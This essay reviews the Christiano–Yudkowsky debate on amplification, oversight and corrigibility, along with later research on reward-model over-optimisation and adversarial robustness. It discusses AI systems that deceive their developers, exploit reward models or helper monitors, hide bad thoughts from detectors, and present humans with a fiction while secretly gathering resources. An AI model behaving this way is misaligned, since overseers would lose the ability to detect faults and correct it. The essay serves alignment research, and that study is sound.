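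The participant had argued that catching such a model would take a complete understanding of its internals. Christiano thought a vague intuition could not rule out every possible technique, which seems right. But he had described hopes for three techniques and had not shown that any would work on a capable model. He accepted that informed oversight and reliability were both hard, and that he needed both. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

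### A bureaucracy in which nobody understands the whole

Informed oversight needs an overseer smarter than the model. Amplification is meant to supply one by combining weaker agents, but Yudkowsky did not see why the whole should be aligned just because its parts are. He compared the scheme to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling the symbols, so that the room appears to understand the language. If the room orders dinner, the person inside cannot express their own taste in food. Similarly, a thousand honest people who each carry out one fragment of a computation cannot ensure that its output is honest if none of them understands what the computation is for.

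As a test, Yudkowsky imagined agents who start the day knowing arithmetic, can understand algebra by evening, and then stop for good. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that makes little sense without calculus. They might do it by mechanically running a smarter program, but then their good intentions would not influence what the program did. If that program also tried to maximise their approval, he expected it to manipulate them.

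Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation without knowing it, and he did not assume that combining aligned parts always preserves alignment. He thought that misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures, and hoped to find ways of combining agents that improve their abilities without adding such pressures. In his view, the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces. He wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. The five toy tasks that he and his colleagues published later in 2018 do not settle it, because a hand-written program already contained the method for splitting up the questions.

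### An aligned AI to train an aligned AI

Yudkowsky's most sweeping objection was that the scheme requires what it is supposed to produce. A model that can imitate people thinking for a day, well enough that the copies remain decent when thousands work together, would already be a powerful general intelligence. If developers can trust it to imitate faithfully, they must already have some way of aligning powerful AI, and he asked why they could not use that directly. Otherwise, they have to get honest work out of a system that may be trying to deceive them.

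Christiano had once suggested a way to do the latter. As Yudkowsky remembered it, developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one aimed only to predict accurately what a person would write. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard those that had predicted badly.

Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many times they would have to ask. Suppose the complete bureaucracy of simulated people sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor targets a billion of them, giving each a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Each run would then contain 1,000 false messages on average.

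The predictor has to pay for this. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so it takes one millionth of the probability away from everything the person might really write. Each time the developers compare its predictions with a message from a real person, it does very slightly worse than an honest rival. After n comparisons, its odds against the rival have shrunk by a factor of

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

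A million comparisons therefore reduce its odds by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, the developers need

n = 1,000,000 × ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 million

comparisons. Each one takes a person a whole day, so the total is about 19,000 years of human thought.

Yudkowsky thought that even this many comparisons would be too few. Dishonest predictors could gamble, as if betting on coin flips. Most would lose, but out of a million, about a thousand could get 1,000 to 1 ahead by luck. Cancelling that lead as well would require odds of a million to 1, which would take about 14 million comparisons. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that the developers would need that many comparisons for each bad predictor. They would also have to run a million predictors for every one that a reckless competitor runs.

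Christiano had offered the method only as one possible approach. By then he had become quite pessimistic about it and given up on it, partly because he doubted that a million predictors would be enough. But he disputed the estimate. He thought that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however small the probability that predictor gave to its false messages. He called this a tricky maths problem of a kind people are good at, but did not set out a solution. His critic, Yudkowsky, would have been interested in a scheme that ran about 20 times slower than its competitors, while Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

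The estimate therefore barely weakens the case for the three techniques that Christiano had moved on to, but it does explain why he needed them. If developers only compare a model with people on ordinary cases, a deliberate and very rare fault barely affects the model's measured performance, and they will need millions of cases to notice it.

Christiano also had an answer to the wider charge of circularity. He wanted to start with agents too weak to do any harmful optimisation and train imperfect copies of them. The copies would "mess up all over the place", but he aimed to ensure that being a lot dumber did not make them less aligned. Yudkowsky did not believe that the process could start from anything so weak. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even given a thousand years. He thought the first model would have to be very smart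 already, and gradient descent would have to align it without help. He compared amplification to building an airplane by joining birds into platforms and platforms into bigger platforms, where the birds would help only if the builders understood aerodynamics well enough to build an airplane.

Christiano conceded much of this. He wrote that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, though one that needed far more computation. He called that a great reason to think amplification would be hard. But amplification can still be worth having for efficiency. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by repeatedly training a network to match the results of its own search. The search had to be one that would play perfect Go with infinite computation, but the designers still needed the repeated training to get good play with a realistic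 amount of it.

### Learning to defer

Christiano hoped to train systems to be corrigible, or willing to be corrected. Yudkowsky thought that corrigibility probably had a simpler core than human values as a whole, but that developers were very unlikely to find it by training on examples labelled by people. He thought deference goes against almost any detailed form that thinking can take, and compared it to believing that 51, which is 3 × 17, is a prime number. A superintelligence with that belief might be possible if it never learned from the losses the belief caused and never repaired the gap in its reasoning. But nobody would get one by training on examples of what people think would follow if 51 were prime, and any system trained that way would probably drop the belief as it became smarter.

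Christiano thought that this objection was aimed at a different proposal. He wanted to require corrigible behaviour on every input, rather than train a model to be corrigible in one situation and hope that it would stay corrigible in new ones. This answers the charge that he was relying on generalisation. But the developers have to enforce the requirement on inputs they have never seen, so the proposal depends entirely on the worst-case techniques.

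Another participant argued that those techniques need theory of the kind MIRI was working on. They wrote that without a clear concept of agency, researchers will not have a clear enough concept of corrigibility to prove worst-case bounds about it. Christiano answered that someone can build an object that moves with the wind without completely defining wind, as long as they know enough about it to design a sail. The comparison works better for adversarial training than for verification, because a sailmaker can keep testing sails until one works, whereas verification requires an exact statement of what is to be proved.

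### How far apart they were

In his closing comment on the MIRI page, Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections "legitimate difficulties" and said that he largely agreed with the account of them. He rejected the alternative of starting from agent foundations, with topics such as decision theory or logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts that one hasn't yet proved), because he thought it would face most of the same problems. Working on those topics first looked to him like procrastination. He thought this work could solve the hard problems, rather than postpone them, mainly if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that worked to align a general AI, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

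They also disagreed about how much trouble to expect in practice. Yudkowsky argued that in a world where Christiano's recursive scheme worked without long delays, generative adversarial networks (GANs), Goodfellow's method of training two networks against each other, would have worked the first time anyone tried them and become stable within six months. Christiano replied that Goodfellow, by his own account, had GANs running the night he thought of them. They were unstable later, but in ways that a theorist would have predicted. Christiano would be content if alignment went about as well as GANs had, provided that the extra work did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI and that researchers could do it while the AI was being scaled up.

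This is the background to Christiano's comparison with a cryptographic library. He put the chance that alignment is that kind of task above one in three, and read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that it is not. But he doubted that this was their most important disagreement. He gave significant weight to the possibility that alignment would need constant repairs, and said that even if Yudkowsky fully convinced him that it would, he would still be far from accepting MIRI's public position.

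### The argument since 2018

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that powerful AI would kill everyone. He said he did not need a proof or absolute certainty, and would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Taken literally, this is a far weaker demand than Christiano's no-catastrophe condition. Yudkowsky still considered it out of reach, because the AI would have to meet it in situations where nobody could safely have trained it.

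If a failure in a dangerous situation would kill everyone, developers cannot put the AI in that situation, see what it does and correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour carries over. This matters for Christiano's answer about squiggles, which was to train on whatever strange inputs the system generates. Christiano had said in 2018 that his methods did not have to work on the first try, because researchers could experiment on smaller systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expected some problems to appear only once a system was capable of killing its operators, when the first attempt would have to succeed.

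The list also contains a stronger form of an objection from the 2018 discussion, that nobody can separate "avoiding catastrophe" from the rest of a task as large as preventing nuclear war. Yudkowsky argued that at least one AI would have to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. An AI that is safe only because it is too weak to do harm, which he compared to a sponge, could not do this. An AI that could do it would be able to cause a catastrophe at almost every step, so it could not just avoid dangerous actions as a cautious server manager avoids the off switch. How much this objection weakens Christiano's position depends on whether the world needs any single AI to do something so drastic. His plan was to make safe systems competitive with unsafe ones, so that developers would have little reason to build the latter.

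Yudkowsky also criticised interpretability, arguing that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano had partly anticipated this in 2018, when he suggested looking for the optimisation that hides the thoughts if they are hidden.

Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on the example of evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who invented contraception. Christiano replied in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want and keep watching the results. He thought that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, he thought the approach might not break down until far beyond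 current human abilities. Yudkowsky called Christiano's essay as a whole a solid contribution, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still gave a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the opposite view. One critic of the book complained of still not knowing MIRI's answer to the breeding argument.

The breeding comparison is better evidence about typical behaviour than about the worst case. People have bred dogs for gentleness over many generations, and some of those dogs still bite. Whether that matters depends on how much harm one bite can do and whether the breeder can try again afterwards.

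## The view that worst-case guarantees may be unnecessary

Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano could get a worst-case guarantee, while Rohin Shah questioned whether alignment needs one. In a comment under one of Christiano's essays, Shah imagined researchers spending several years trying to build a system that they know to be secure. They fail because nobody can obtain that knowledge, but they never find a proof that it is impossible. Meanwhile, every AI system that developers actually train turns out to be robust enough that it never fails catastrophically. In that scenario, the guarantee was unnecessary and most of the work on it was useless.

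Shah's scenario depends on the difference between a model being safe and people knowing that it is safe. Christiano's own description of adversarial testing suggests how large this difference can be. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a model's Nth failure. A laboratory that searches for a year finds 24 failures, and fixing them all provides no evidence about the 25th. If the model then encounters a thousand times as many situations in use, about ten more failures appear. Christiano used the example to show that failures will remain after testing, but it does not specify how bad they are. If all ten are benign, the model was safe all along, but its developers could not have learned this by searching for failures.

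Christiano would settle for less only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah thought people would have to find one mainly by conceptual thinking, and he was pessimistic about that. Experiments and theory can give researchers a sense of what is difficult, but he doubted they would yield anything as definite as Christiano wanted. He held this view tentatively, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

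Shah also complained that solving every robustness problem then under study would still not explain why an amplified agent is robust. This seems to conflict with his first complaint, because it suggests that existing research delivers too little, while the first suggests that Christiano asked for too much. The two complaints are compatible if the research is worth doing even without producing a guarantee. Shah was still excited about adversarial training, verification and interpretability because each could remove some ways of failing.

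### Why Christiano kept the high standard

Christiano's main defence was that a demanding target makes researchers judge honestly whether a method is good enough. In *My research methodology*, he describes applying this by trying to tell a plausible story in which a proposed algorithm leads to disaster. If he can, he rejects the algorithm as a solution for the worst case and looks for another.

In one of Christiano's stories, an AI learns from human feedback on the results of its plans. It finds a plan to secretly gather resources and use them to show people a fiction, which can look much better than any future it could really bring about. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. That was enough for him to give up on human feedback as a worst-case solution. In the discussion under the essay, he said he treats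 a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't.

This rule is easier to apply consistently than a forecast, because two researchers who disagree about the chance of disaster may still agree that a story contradicts nothing they know. But the rule doesn't measure how likely the disaster is, so it can't show whether a rejected method would have been good enough in practice, which was Shah's point. It also works only if the search for a better algorithm ends. Christiano's intuition was that it would. An AI that strategically deceives its makers seemed to him like badly insecure software, the result of a mistake its designers could have avoided. A commenter objected that nobody yet knew how to write code that avoids that mistake.

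### Schemes that depend on helpers

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, started from a more pessimistic view of robustness but reached a conclusion closer to Shah's. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it argued that a moderately well-resourced adversary could probably exploit every existing machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial, including superhuman Go programs. It estimated only a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It used a lenient definition of "solved", requiring only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will have to align the first transformative AI using parts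 that an adversary can fool.

FAR.AI was less worried about strangers fooling the finished AI than about the AI fooling the models used to train it. Most alignment schemes have a main system, which developers will deploy, and helpers, which train it or check it. If the main system learns to exploit a helper, it can end up misaligned while the helper reports that all is well. FAR.AI rated the danger for five kinds of scheme, and called the ratings subjective:

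| Scheme | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

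The most familiar scheme in the first row is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main system, or policy, learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Any answer that fools the reward model gets a high score, so training pushes the policy towards exploiting the reward model, which is its helper. Scalable oversight gives the human judges AI assistance, but training still rewards the policy for fooling whatever produces the score. Training a model only to imitate people doesn't reward this, but the model can't do much better than they do.

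Amplification is an intermediate case. A model that queries copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions the copies are likely to get wrong. But it may also have very good information about its own weaknesses, and an error in one answer can spread to every answer that builds on it. FAR.AI rated only the imitation-based version. Christiano also wanted the overseer to use adversarial training, which can favour models whose flaws its search misses. FAR.AI pointed to a 2017 experiment in which adversarially trained networks resisted the usual attacks but still failed on adversarial examples made for another network.

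Auditing tools seem safer because the main system never trains on their verdicts, but developers can still indirectly select for a system that fools them. A laboratory that has spent a lot of money on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and run the check again, and each attempt is another chance to produce a bad model that the tool wrongly passes.

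### Making faults survivable

FAR.AI thought that work on robustness should continue, but was more excited about schemes that tolerate faults. It compared the two approaches to those in computer security, where engineers can fix a program's flaws or limit the damage they cause by restricting what the program is allowed to do.

One way is to isolate helpers. If a helper only checks the main system, the main system should not be able to query it, and developers should not train on its results. Another way is to use several helpers that work very differently, in the hope that at least one will detect a problem. Their errors may not be independent, though, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others.

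Where an overseer has to provide the training signal, developers can reduce the optimisation pressure on it by starting from a model that imitates people and optimising only a little further. They can also periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the latest overseer, which then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. Differences between the old and new runs may also reveal an exploit.

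People far more worried about AI than Shah can reach a similar conclusion. *useful does not mean secure*, an essay on the security standard, quotes a passage arguing that humans cannot secure anything against a superintelligence, would find it very hard to know if they had, and so should avoid having to outwit one at all.

FAR.AI still required AI systems to avoid catastrophe. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. If somebody puts misleading stickers on road signs, the model mistakenly gives 3 points for driving round the block repeatedly. An attacker can waste the passenger's time, but a crash still scores lowest. This resembles Christiano's idea of a wide margin around catastrophe, except that FAR.AI hoped to get some of the safety from how developers arrange the models, instead of requiring it from each model separately.

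### Does a reward model have to be robust?

A commenter on the essay disputed its claim about RLHF, arguing that the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the current policy gives, because developers deploy the policy and not the reward model. If the policy starts giving answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, those answers show up in the data that people review. People mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, a fragile reward model only increases the amount of feedback people have to supply, and the commenter expected larger models to need less of it.

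An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows both the danger and the force of this reply. A model has three possible answers to a question, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the first above the second, but a spurious feature makes it give the third, which is the worst, the highest score.

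Suppose developers use this reward model to pick the best of four answers. The bad answer appears among the four only about 8% of the time, and the chosen answer's average quality is 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a random answer. If they pick from a hundred answers, the bad one appears 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.47.

Training a policy for millions of steps is like picking from an enormous number of answers. In an idealised version, it changes the probability p₀(z) of each answer z to

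p(z) ∝ p₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ)

where r is the reward, and a smaller λ lets the policy move further from where it started. Suppose that the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. At λ = 0.1, the policy gives the bad answer 9% of the time and average quality is still good, at 0.82. At λ = 0.01, it gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time. Making the error rarer at the start does not help much. The bad answer overtakes the best one when λ drops to about 0.03. If it had started at one in a million instead of 2%, this would happen at about 0.008, so an error 20,000 times rarer survives only about four times as much optimisation.

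But by the time the policy gives the bad answer 9% of the time, people who look at a hundred outputs are almost certain to see it. When training exploits an error, it makes that error common and therefore easy to find. So the commenter's reply works for this kind of error, but not for a model that behaves well in training and turns malign on some rare input. Nothing in training makes such an input more common, so reviewers may never see the failure.

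One co-author of the essay partly accepted the reply. They worried that people might have to correct nearly every exploit separately. The reward model would then save little work, and developers might as well train the policy directly on human judgements. Adversarial training had not removed vulnerabilities with practical amounts of computation, and they saw no reason why RLHF would do better by accident. They also feared that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour might develop a component that works against its developers, and that later corrections might only teach this component to hide.

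The commenter thought that exploiting a reward model would probably lower productivity somewhat, and that this would show up early and give companies a strong reason to fix it. But they were assuming a low-stakes setting throughout. They agreed that when stakes are high, a reward model that was never wrong would be very valuable, because developers could use it to block catastrophic outputs before they took effect.

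### Over-optimisation since 2025

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in 2022 both when they trained a policy and when they only picked the best of several answers. Later experiments support fault tolerance for errors that people can find and correct, but also show that correction has limits. These experiments did not test for catastrophic failures, so they are weak evidence about whether high-stakes systems need stronger guarantees.

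Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test of the commenter's reply in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models that mostly had 70 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected fresh comparisons of the policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. After one round, the policies that had moved furthest from their starting point scored below zero with the stand-in judge. When the researchers reset the policy each round, scores after four rounds stayed positive even at that distance. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

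Resetting the policy at the start of each round, much as FAR.AI had proposed, was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. They attributed this to the policy's answers losing variety, which left later training with little to learn from. The result supports the worry that correction can come too late, although the cause they proposed is more mundane than a hidden component.

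Averaging the reward models from all the rounds worked no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest of their scores helped more once the reward models were larger. But these were all copies of the same starting network, so the result is weak evidence about helpers as different from one another as FAR.AI wanted.

A reward model does not have to be right everywhere to be useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that the harmful errors are mainly among the highest-scoring answers. Under moderate optimisation, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly performed close to a perfect one, even though it misgraded the rest.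 That fits the commenter's claim that accuracy matters only for the answers the policy is moving toward. It also explains why the errors are hard to avoid, since training keeps moving the policy toward the answers that score highest.

The commenter also suggested avoiding the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The essay's author suspected that the exploitation would continue implicitly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation under this method too, so the author was probably right.

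Correction may also have to be fast. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its score from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320, training made 141 right answers wrong and corrected only four. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A reviewer who knew the correct answers would notice the problem at once, but one who judged by how much the text sounded like a lawyer's might approve.

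*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another run, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. It proposes continually updating the reward model using the policy's internal states, so that the policy has no fixed target to exploit.

Frequent updates still depend on the judge being right. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the stand-in judge defined what counted as a good answer, so no policy could fool it. Real judges can be fooled. FAR.AI's essay describes a case in which a system learned during training to make an object look grasped when it wasn't. More feedback from the people it had fooled would only have rewarded the same behavior.

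## Whether larger models and more data remove adversarial errors

In 2018, Christiano and Yudkowsky made claims about image classifiers that later experiments can test. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. Yudkowsky thought that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the "squiggles", and he doubted that a competitive method without them would arrive before somebody tried to build general AI.

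Both views could be right, because removing the errors might take larger models and more data than anyone can afford. The important questions are how fast the errors fall as networks and datasets grow, and how much it would cost to remove the rest.

### The training loop

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that a network must sort into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. In the standard test, an adversary may change each number by up to 8/255 of its range, so a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108.

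Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training photographs and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value a small step, say 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, move it back to that limit.
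4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels.
6. Start again with a new batch.

The first four steps approximate the "max" in the local-robustness formula, and the fifth reduces it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that making new alterations for every batch means each training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

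When Christiano made his guess, the available evidence came from Mądry and colleagues, who had reason to write that secure neural networks were "within reach". They restarted the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered together with no extreme outliers. This suggested that the search was finding changes about as bad as any that a similar method could find. Their best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks. But their CIFAR-10 network reached only 46%, and they found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

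### Progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, retests published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score if somebody finds a stronger attack. Its entries show how far the field has come:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
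| Best entry dated 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry dated 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four. In April 2026, the 2024 network was still at the top of the list. This may be partly because researchers had lost interest in the benchmark, so it is weak evidence of a barrier. But that network still failed on more than a quarter of the test photographs.

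Even these scores are upper limits, since they count only the failures that known attacks find. One network's score of 75.28% under AutoAttack would have put it first, but a stronger attack cut it to 73.10%. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Larger networks and more data account for much of the progress, as Christiano expected. The 2023 entry used 50 million photographs generated by another neural network, and the 2024 entry used 300 million. The extra scale also seems to have recovered most of the accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training had sacrificed. That accuracy is now about one percentage point below that of the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network.

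That network is an easy comparison, however. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary classifier on record, which is 99.5% accurate. On unaltered photographs, the robust networks were on average 12 percentage points worse, and none came within four points. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, so they made nearly 13 times as many mistakes as the ordinary classifier. Part of the gap exists because researchers often build robust networks on older designs. When each network was compared with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank to 7.6 points.

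These figures count against the hope for a competitive method in Christiano's sense, because a company that doesn't expect attacks would choose the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the ten most robust networks averaged 13 points below the best ordinary one, although the adversary in that test could change each value by only half as much.

### Why robustness takes more data

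Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues put their claim in the title of a 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A simplified calculation shows how robustness can require more data.

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 measurements and belongs to one of two classes. Each measurement averages 0.05 above or below zero, depending on the class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single measurement provides almost no information about the class, but combining all of them provides much more. For each measurement, a simple learner uses its training examples to estimate the direction and size of the difference between the classes. It then classifies a new input by adding up the measurements, weighted by these estimates. The adversary may shift every measurement by up to 0.03.

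| Training examples | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 99.7% | 87% |

With 100 examples, the learner gets many of the weights wrong. On ordinary inputs these errors largely cancel out, because the noise is as likely to push one way as the other. The adversary pushes every measurement in the harmful direction, so the errors add up. More data helps a great deal, but even a learner with perfect weights is wrong 13% of the time under attack, because some inputs lie so close to the boundary between the classes that a permitted change moves them across it.

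Adding ordinary training data can also stop helping long before the errors are gone. Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) using a task with no noise. Every input lies on one of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to decide which. They trained a network on a million points. Its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and it made no errors on ten million random test points. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so some points on the spheres were misclassified even though random testing had found none.

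The arithmetic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that there are 500 dimensions and that the network assigns a point x to the inner sphere when

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² < 1

The model is right everywhere only if each coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Suppose half are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so all 500 are outside this range. A random point's length is spread about evenly across the directions, so only the average coefficient, 0.8, matters. The sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35 on the outer one, and both answers are right. The chance that a random point gives a wrong answer is less than one in a million billion.

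An adversary can choose a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with coefficient 1.2. The sum there is 1.2, so the network classifies the point as being on the outer sphere. A typical point on the inner sphere doesn't have to move all the way to such an axis to be misclassified. Moving it by 0.26 in a direction that favours the larger coefficients is enough, while two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart. Nearly every input is therefore close to an error that random testing would never find.

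This example illustrates well what Yudkowsky meant by a squiggle. Once the network stops making errors on its training data, more data of the same kind does little to correct the axes. But the example doesn't show that adversarial training would fail. A search that follows the gradient should find the bad axes quickly, and the network can represent the correct boundary. A person can see the rule at once because every point is exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre, but no rule that simple identifies photographs of cats.

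### The cost of reaching human level

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what more scale would achieve. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic photographs, and fitted the resulting losses with a formula of the kind that developers use for language models:

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training photographs, and the other quantities come from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic photographs resemble real ones.

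The fit implies that networks and datasets should grow at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, developers should use a network about nine times larger and about eleven times more data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice and found that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third the size scored about one point higher. The formula was therefore useful for networks somewhat beyond those used to fit it.

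The long-range predictions of Bartoldson and colleagues are less encouraging. They expect accuracy under attack to level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. People are about that accurate, and a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. A million such chips would need 75 years. They say only that their best network took over 10²¹ operations, so it used a little more than a billionth of the computation needed to match people, or possibly several billionths.

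The researchers estimated human accuracy from the 2,629 altered photographs, out of 10,000, that fooled their best network. Three people classified these photographs and were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming people would also have been right about every photograph the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Many of the errors were reasonable, because in 727 cases the researchers judged that the altered photograph no longer clearly showed the animal or vehicle on its label. Some of these photographs showed a different one. For example, an altered photograph of a horse could lead both people and the network to confidently identify another animal.

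Some of the remaining "error" on this benchmark lies in the labels, so a perfect score is the wrong target. Without the 727 invalid photographs, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. The comparison is imperfect because all three people belonged to the research team and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them.

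On this evidence, Christiano was right that more capacity and data keep reducing the errors, and the fitted curve shows no sign of this stopping before networks reach roughly human accuracy. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the amounts that real projects could have, and the estimate of 10³⁰ operations for thumbnail photographs strongly supports it. That estimate does extrapolate by almost nine orders of magnitude, for one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would need better algorithms and designs. A method a thousand times more efficient would still need 10²⁷ operations, which is enormous for such a small task.

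### What robust networks still accept as a cat

Accuracy under attack describes only the neighbourhoods of real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked further away. For each class, they considered every possible image that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including images that no camera would ever produce. They generated samples by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, then estimated in how many directions the samples vary:

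d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1.

Real photographs of one class have a d of about 10, while the images that an ordinarily trained network confidently accepts have a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The accepted images fill almost the whole space, so every image is near one that the network would call a cat. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the squared distance from a random image to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set spreads from a few directions to all of them. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is 512.

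Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions, although they weren't trained to do so. The most robust had a d of about 250. Some samples from a network that scores 71.07% on the leaderboard looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, while samples from less robust networks mostly looked like noise. This is the study's best sign that adversarial training can bring a network's categories closer to people's, not just fix individual mistakes.

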